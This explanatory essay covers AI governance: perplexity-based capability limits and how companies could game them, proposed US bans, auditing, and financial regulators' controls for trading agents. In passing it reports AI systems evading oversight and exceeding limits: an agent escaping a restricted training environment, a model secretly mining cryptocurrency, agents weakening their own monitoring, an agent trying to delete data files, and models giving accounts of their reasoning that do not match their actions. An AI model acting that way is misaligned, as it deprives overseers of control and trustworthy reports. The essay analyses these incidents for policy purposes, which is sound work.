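OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents limits as a way to keep building AI without people losing control of it. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, and a company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI suggests measuring the limits by perplexity, as its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed a week earlier (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*).

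Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, with lower scores being better. A model that always gave the correct next word a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely words. Researchers often quote the logarithm of perplexity instead and call it the loss.

Perplexity has advantages as a measure. It changes gradually, whereas a benchmark stops being useful once models answer everything correctly. A company can also measure it during training. A limit on compute alone would miss gains in efficiency, but a model that gets more out of the same chips should have a lower perplexity. METR researcher Ajeya Cotra called perplexity a natural measure for setting limits.

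Scores from different companies aren't directly comparable, though, because models process text in chunks called tokens, and each company divides text differently. Suppose a model needs 1,000 bits to encode a passage of 2,000 characters. If the passage is split into 500 tokens, that is 2 bits per token and a perplexity of 4. If it is split into 400 tokens, that is 2.5 bits per token and a perplexity of 5.7, although the model predicts the passage equally well. Measuring bits per character fixes this, since both versions come to 0.5. Companies would also have to use the same test passages, because this measure does not remove differences in what the models were trained on.

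The more serious problem is that perplexity covers only pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A limit set slightly beyond GPT-4 in 2023 would therefore have allowed nearly all the progress between the two, including the models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length.

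Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's scores and offering to work on shared measures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to using it to set a limit. He argues that loss misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that a limit based on it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

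Gaming the test would probably be easier than gaming an ordinary benchmark, because a company trying to stay under a limit wants its model to look worse. It could train the model on more computer code and less text that resembles the test passages, or submit an early version and keep training afterwards. An outside tester could choose secret passages, but would still need proof that it had the right model.

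Kaplan's point about reinforcement learning matters for safety as well as fairness. The researchers whose model secretly mined cryptocurrency blamed reinforcement learning for the behavior. A limit that encouraged companies to do more of it could produce models that behave worse despite having the same perplexity scores.

Pachocki suggested combining perplexity with other measurements, and that seems necessary. Perplexity could give early warning that a stronger model is coming, while tests of the finished model and figures on how much research AI does would cover what perplexity misses.

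Even a perfect measure would leave the agreement incomplete. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen if one didn't. It did say the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But OpenAI took three months to notice that one of its models had spent somebody else's crypto tokens, so a monitoring test that companies grade themselves would not be very reliable.

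There is some evidence that companies will stop voluntarily. In September, after an agent escaped from a restricted training environment, OpenAI paused training and testing of its strongest models. Constantin reports that the company says this had "a real competitive cost". That disadvantage is the reason for wanting a shared limit, but it is also a reason to expect companies to cheat, because one that secretly carried on would gain ground on those that had stopped. The limits would also have to cover unreleased models, since those are the most likely to be doing AI research.

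### Banning superintelligence, or only self-improvement

A law could bind companies that refuse to join an agreement. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw AI far more capable than people, along with any system that has one of a list of precursor traits. Banning precursors makes sense in principle, because waiting until a superintelligent system exists would be too late. But a broader list also bans more ordinary products. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), published in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that the list already covers existing systems. If the list were much narrower, a company could train a model that was dangerous in a way the list omitted.

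Casar's alternative is better aimed at the research loop, and it would leave most uses of AI alone. But it is hard to define what counts as AI building better AI. AI already writes most of the leading companies' code, so a strict definition would ban what they do today. A looser one might allow AI to help as long as people direct the research, but a company could comply by having someone approve each step without really reading it.

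A limit on the speed of research would be harder to comply with in name only. Congress could require a company to report when its research is moving, for example, three times as fast as it did before AI took part, and to stop at some higher multiple. This speedup is hard to measure reliably. Even with unusually good access, METR's estimate for Anthropic ranged from 1.3 to 3 times. Regulators would probably have to combine several rough measures and act on the more worrying ones.

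Either ban would also apply only within US jurisdiction. A company could move its research to another country, or a foreign competitor could continue its own. Controls on chip sales would make both slower and more expensive, but the research loop is dangerous because it might need few new chips.

### The White House accord and its auditors

The accord is weaker than either bill, but companies have agreed to it. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work a month before they have a common standard to audit against.

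The agreed dates concern how a company manages risk, not how capable its models are, so a company could pass every audit while its research kept accelerating. Knight Capital's annual review of its trading controls had a similar weakness.

AI companies choose and pay their auditors, so they may not rehire one that causes trouble. Access to confidential information is another problem. METR's agreement with Anthropic suggests a reasonable minimum. Anthropic could remove confidential facts from the published assessment, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and say whether its own conclusions depended on those facts. An auditor without that right might have to publish a reassuring summary that leaves out what it could not discuss.

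Audits would also have to be frequent. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow about tenfold in a year, so controls approved for one model in an annual audit could be applied to a far more capable one before the next audit. With audits every three months, the horizon would grow by a factor of about 1.8 between audits.

The companies could still use the accord to agree on stronger limits. Altman has noted that they already agreed under it to set safety standards, and suggested that a discussion of perplexity could contribute to those standards. The auditors could then run the same tests at all six companies and check how much compute each gives to research, which would at least provide the outside check missing from OpenAI's proposal.

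## Financial regulators' plans for AI agents

Financial regulators can already inspect banks, demand their records and fine them, which puts them in a stronger position than anyone trying to limit AI research. So far they have mostly given advice about AI agents. The most widely shared advice comes from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 group of large economies set up after the 2008 crisis to coordinate national financial authorities.

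### Twelve practices that bind nobody

The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) came out for consultation on 10 June, and the final version followed on 15 October. A financial firm that adopted all 12 practices would:

1. match its use of AI to its strategy and its appetite for risk, under the board's oversight
2. make clear who is responsible for AI
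3. include AI in its ordinary risk management, and document where it uses AI
4. update its oversight and skills as AI changes
5. assess how important and how risky each use of AI is, before launch and afterwards
6. choose models that suit the task and its risks
7. keep the data its AI relies on accurate, complete and secure
8. understand how far it can explain what its AI does, and consider other controls where it can't
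9. test each use of AI and monitor how well it performs
10. have people oversee each use, according to its risk and autonomy
11. manage AI-related cyber attacks and IT failures
12. manage its dependence on outside AI suppliers.

The FSB calls these practices a menu, not an international standard, and firms can do less if they are small or their use of AI is low-risk. In its commentary *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), the law firm Skadden still expects the practices to influence supervisors. That seems likely, because a supervisor can ask a bank why it does less than the list suggests, and after an accident the bank would struggle to explain why it had ignored published advice.

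The FSB calls it a misconception that involving a person makes oversight effective, and says that people can't practically monitor agents' decisions in real time as firms use more agents. An agent can take hundreds of steps towards a goal and go wrong at any of them. If each step has a 0.1% chance of error, a task of 300 steps has a 26% chance of containing at least one error.

The FSB therefore suggests that monitoring may sometimes need the help of another AI. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* treats this as the main message for banks. In the 300-step task, a monitor that caught 90% of errors would cut the chance of an undetected error to about 3%. If the monitor shared many of the agent's blind spots and caught only half, the chance would be 14%. Anthropic had this problem in its shop when it put one copy of a model in charge of another.

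The FSB recommends "red teaming", in which testers deliberately attack a system, and trying out agents in controlled environments before they go live. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reports that one life insurer found in tests before launch that people could manipulate its agents into trying to reach systems they had no permission to use, and that one agent tried to delete data files.

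Test results can also go out of date without the firm knowing. The FSB warns that suppliers may change the model behind a product without adequate notice. Some large banks now write notification clauses into their contracts and repeat their assessments on a schedule. A firm could also rerun its tests automatically every day, since a changed model would probably answer some of them differently.

The FSB wants firms to share information securely about incidents, near misses and unusual performance. This would help most with faults in a model that several firms use, because one firm might discover a fault weeks before the others. But a firm that reports a near miss bears the embarrassment while its competitors get most of the benefit, so voluntary sharing will probably produce too few reports.

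The final version still has 12 practices on the same subjects as the consultation draft. DIGIT reports that the FSB added material on AI agents, documentation, transparency and outside suppliers. The Global Financial Markets Association, an industry body, had asked in its consultation response that the practices and case studies not become prescriptive (GFMA, 2026), and they remain voluntary.

The biggest gap in these plans is in how firms affect one another. The FSB recognises that reliance on the same models and data could make firms act alike and worsen a shortage of liquidity. Yet firms would carry out nearly all its practices alone, with information sharing and joint exercises the main exceptions. A bank can count its own AI suppliers, but it can't see how many of its competitors' agents would sell on the same news.

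The practices were also not designed for the risks of the most advanced models, although Orrick (2026) notes that some of them would help.

### Eight controls and one faulty order

In its submission to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), a company called DXRG suggested eight controls as the minimum an agent needs before it can safely place its first order. DXRG has a commercial interest in the subject, but most of the controls are well established in trading or computer security.

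A hypothetical order shows what each control does. A fund tells its agent to buy £200,000 of a British company's shares, which cost £4 each, so the agent should buy 50,000. London share prices are usually quoted in pence, so the agent divides them by 100 to get pounds. Overnight, the fund's data supplier switches to pounds. The agent receives a price of 4 instead of 400, divides it by 100, and calculates that each share costs 4p. It orders 5 million shares, which would actually cost £20 million.

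| Control | How it works | Effect on this order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identity | Each order names the agent and a responsible person | None, because the agent is genuine |
| Least privilege | The agent can do only what its job requires | None, because buying shares is its job |
| Fixed limits | Software blocks any order above £500,000 | Blocks it |
| Approval | A person must approve orders above £250,000 | Would probably catch it if the limit failed |
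| Records | A log keeps the data, orders and approvals | Shows the cause afterwards |
| Independent monitoring | A separate program compares trades with instructions | Would raise an alarm if shares had been bought |
| Kill switch | Staff cancel open orders and withdraw the agent's permission to trade | Would stop further orders |
| Staged recovery | The agent restarts without real money, then with low limits | Shows whether the fault is still there |

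The fixed limit catches this order only if the price used to value it comes from a source other than the agent. At the agent's price of 4p, the order appears to be worth exactly £200,000 and passes. The person approving orders could also miss the error if the screen showed the agent's valuation. Citigroup's trader similarly relied on a screen that displayed a wrong value.

The limit also fails if the agent splits its purchase. If it sends 100 orders for 50,000 shares each, every order is worth £200,000, the amount the fund intended to spend, and none needs approval. A cap of £1 million on the day's total would let five through, leaving the fund with £800,000 of shares it didn't want. Independent monitoring could catch the problem sooner, because the second order already takes the total to twice what the fund intended. If the monitor can suspend the agent automatically, the excess is about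 £200,000. If it sends an email that somebody reads ten minutes later, only the daily cap would stop the orders in the meantime.

The Financial Stability Board recommends least privilege, which means giving agents, and any agents they create, only the permissions their tasks require. This does not help in the fund example, but it would greatly limit the damage if someone took control of the agent. The fund's agent does not need to withdraw money, borrow or trade derivatives. Without those permissions, an attacker could trick it into buying the wrong shares but could not empty the account.

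Language models need more careful record-keeping than ordinary programs, because a model can write a plausible account of its reasoning that does not match what it did. MSP Advisory, a consultancy that responded to the FSB, argues that firms should treat such explanations as unverified. It wants records that would let an outside examiner reconstruct an important decision without help from the people who made it. In this case the examiner would need the supplier's original price of 4, because the agent might explain only that the shares looked cheap.

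Staged recovery is the least familiar of the eight. After the error, staff would first run the agent on live prices without sending its orders to the market. If it still tried to order 5 million shares, staff would know the fault remained. Once it passed this test, they could let it trade up to £10,000 a day, with a person approving every order, before restoring its usual limits. Knight Capital had no such process, and its attempted fix spread the fault to seven more servers.

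OpenAI reported in 2026 that some of its agents had weakened the monitoring they were subject to, so an agent's limits have to be enforced by separate software that it has no permission to change. If a fund set a £500,000 limit for its agent, for example, the fund's broker could enforce it, and the monitoring program could read the broker's list of trades instead of the agent's own log.

Trading by AI agents could still harm the market even if all eight controls worked perfectly. If 500 funds used the same data supplier and their agents made the same mistake, each fund could buy £1 million of shares before reaching its daily cap. Together they would buy £500 million of shares instead of the £100 million they had intended. No fund would have broken a limit, and only someone who could see all the orders would know that they had the same cause.

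### The Bank of England looks beyond single firms

The Bank of England has said more about this shared risk than most regulators have. Sarah Breeden, its deputy governor for financial stability, set out the Bank's thinking in a speech on 30 June 2026.

Breeden doubted that a person could approve everything an agent does, and a rough calculation supports this. If each approval takes 30 seconds, an agent that places one order a second would need 30 people approving its orders at all times. A firm that employed them would save little by using an agent. People can still set an agent's limits, approve its unusual orders and decide whether to restart it after a fault.

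Breeden also said that market-wide halts for faulty AI were under study. US exchanges already halt trading when prices fall too far, but that stops every trader, and only after the damage shows in prices. A halt aimed at faulty AI could stop just the agents that shared the fault, perhaps before prices had moved much, but exchanges would have to know which orders came from those agents. EU and UK rules already require a firm to trace an order to the algorithm behind it. A regulator would also need to know which company's model, and which version, the algorithm was using. Identifying the 500 funds' agents would be harder still, because they might run on different models and share only a supplier of prices.

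Before halting an AI agent, somebody would have to decide within minutes whether it was faulty or just reacting to bad news. A price trigger avoids that judgement, which is a large part of its appeal. One compromise would be to slow suspected agents' orders automatically and let people decide whether to halt them.

A third idea in the speech was that agents' goals might include public aims as well as profit. Suppose an agent can earn its firm an extra £50,000 by selling quickly, but doing so destabilises the market and costs other investors £80,000. An agent rewarded only for profit sells quickly. If its designers subtract a fraction w of other investors' losses from its reward, it sells slowly when w is above 0.625, because the penalty of £80,000 × w then exceeds the £50,000 gain.

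This would work even where no rule forbids the behaviour, but it has two serious problems. First, other people's losses are very hard to measure, and an agent might learn to reduce the measured losses instead of the real ones. Second, a firm that adopted a high w would earn less than its competitors, so a regulator would have to impose it on all of them. Directly limiting how fast agents can sell would achieve some of the same benefit and be much easier to check.

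The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* of 26 November cited recent incidents in which agents, alone or in groups, were hard to control. The concern is mostly about the future, since very few firms in the Bank's survey let agents act freely. But the firms surveyed reported patchy monitoring, which is a poor basis for giving agents more freedom.

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury for a "wait-and-see" approach to AI, and called for AI-specific stress tests. The Bank had seen no systemic risk a few months earlier. Its best answer to the criticism is the work it has done since, including Breeden's speech, the survey and Project Logos, its simulation of AI portfolio managers.

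That work is useful, but it is still mostly research. Waiting makes sense while few agents trade freely, because rules written too early may suit the wrong technology. The drawback is that detailed rules can take years. The EU's regulation on algorithmic trading came out nearly seven years after the flash crash. The stress tests would be a sensible middle course because the Bank could run them without settling on any rule. It could send the same false news or faulty prices to test versions of many firms' agents and add up the orders they tried to place. This would show the agents' combined reaction, which no firm can see alone.

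Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank and chair of the FSB, has asked for something similar for cyber attacks. Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*, reports that in August Bailey told financial firms and technology companies to prepare for disruption that hits several firms, or a technology they share, at the same time.

### When a bank can't do without its AI

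Jon Danielsson, an economist at the London School of Economics who studies financial crises, objects to relying on kill switches for AI. If a bank depends on an AI system, nobody can simply switch it off, because its work still has to be done.

One of the FSB's case studies shows how quickly a firm can come to depend on AI. A large insurer used AI to draft its preliminary assessments of potential customers, which cut the time for each from 1–3 working days to about 45 seconds. It receives roughly 4,000 requests a month, or about 190 per working day. If it later kept only enough trained staff to handle 50 a day, switching off the AI for a week would leave a backlog of 700 requests. The AI could draft those in about nine hours once it was switched back on, so the outage would be a nuisance. But if the fault were permanent, the backlog would grow by 140 every working day until the insurer hired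 and trained more people. A bank that used AI to make same-day payments would have less time to recover and would be in trouble within hours.

Switching off AI across a whole market could make a sell-off worse. Suppose each round of selling triggers another round half as large, a loop gain of 0.5. If a halt removed agents that supplied half of the liquidity, the gain would rise to 1 and the selling would not die out on its own. If the agents instead accounted for half of the triggered selling and supplied no liquidity, halting them would lower the gain to 0.25. Whoever ordered the halt would therefore need to know how much of the liquidity and how much of the triggered selling came from the agents.

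There are at least three ways to make a shutdown safer.

**Fallback systems.** The Financial Stability Board (FSB) suggests that firms' exit plans for important uses of AI might include switching to another supplier or doing the work manually. Another supplier helps when one company's model fails, but it may not have enough computing power to take on hundreds of its competitor's customers at once, and its model might have the same fault. For trading, a simple program with fixed rules would often be a better fallback, since it only has to reduce the firm's positions safely until people can take over. Manual work is the most independent option, but it requires staff who still know how to do it, and the FSB lists the loss of such skills among the risks of AI.

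A firm can also tighten an agent's limits in steps, for example by halving the maximum order size every ten minutes or allowing only trades that reduce the agent's existing positions. The second option addresses the problem of stopping an agent halfway through a hedge. Both give other traders time to replace the agent's liquidity. However, they are a poor response to a program that is plainly out of control. Knight was losing about $10 million a minute, so a gradual reduction over 40 minutes would have been very expensive.

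**Rehearsed shutdowns** would test whether the other two work. A bank could switch off an agent for an hour on a quiet day, measure the backlog, and try a longer period next time. The board would also learn how dependent the bank had become. If staff could no longer cope after an hour, the bank should probably restore some of their capacity before giving the agent more to do. Regulators could ask several firms to rehearse together, since they may all rely on the same fallback.

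These measures answer Danielsson's objection reasonably well for a single trading desk, which a firm can usually close for a day without serious harm, but much less well for a model that a bank uses across payments, lending and customer service, or that many banks share. For such models, deciding in advance how much to depend on them is the more reliable safeguard. The FSB says boards could prohibit some uses, such as fully automated decisions in critical parts of the business.

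### Where AI law applies

The EU AI Act is the most detailed AI law, but it has few rules for trading. Its strictest duties for users of AI apply to a list of "high-risk" purposes. In finance, these are judging individuals' creditworthiness, and assessing risks and setting prices for their life and health insurance. A company that supplies AI for any high-risk purpose must build in logs and a way for people to oversee and stop it. The list does not include trading shares, managing a bank's cash or ordering goods.

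An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties that do apply to finance, the National Law Review reported that month. The rules for uses such as credit scoring will now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and those for AI built into certain regulated products from 2 August 2028.

The Act's rules for companies that develop general-purpose models have also applied since August 2025. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which in the Act means large-scale harm from the model to society, not specifically a financial crisis. A developer could therefore comply without testing how thousands of copies of its model would trade in a falling market.

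Trading agents in the EU fall mainly under older laws. The 2017 regulation on algorithmic trading requires limits, monitoring and a way to cancel all orders, whether or not a program uses AI. Devin, who responded to the FSB's consultation, points out that the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers financial firms' IT resilience and their outside technology suppliers. DORA also requires firms to report major IT incidents to their supervisors, which makes it stronger than the FSB's voluntary sharing. But a terrible trade by an agent might not count as an IT incident if every computer worked normally.

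The United States and Singapore both helped to shape the FSB's practices, but their approaches at home differ. Michelle Bowman, the US Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, chairs the FSB committee responsible for the work. In a July speech, she argued for lighter oversight of low-risk uses of AI and said that regulators should emphasise innovation (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman*). Responsibility for AI in US finance is divided. The Fed supervises banks, while the SEC, which received the House Democrats' letter about customers' trading agents, oversees brokers. Singapore has a single regulator for banks, insurers and markets, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS). Its deputy managing director, Ho Hern Shin, led the group that drafted the practices (FSB, 2026). In November 2025 MAS proposed AI risk guidelines, which cover AI agents, for all the financial institutions it supervises. A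 single regulator can more easily notice that a bank, a broker and an insurer all rely on the same model, but Singapore's market is small, and most of the trading that could cause a worldwide problem takes place elsewhere.
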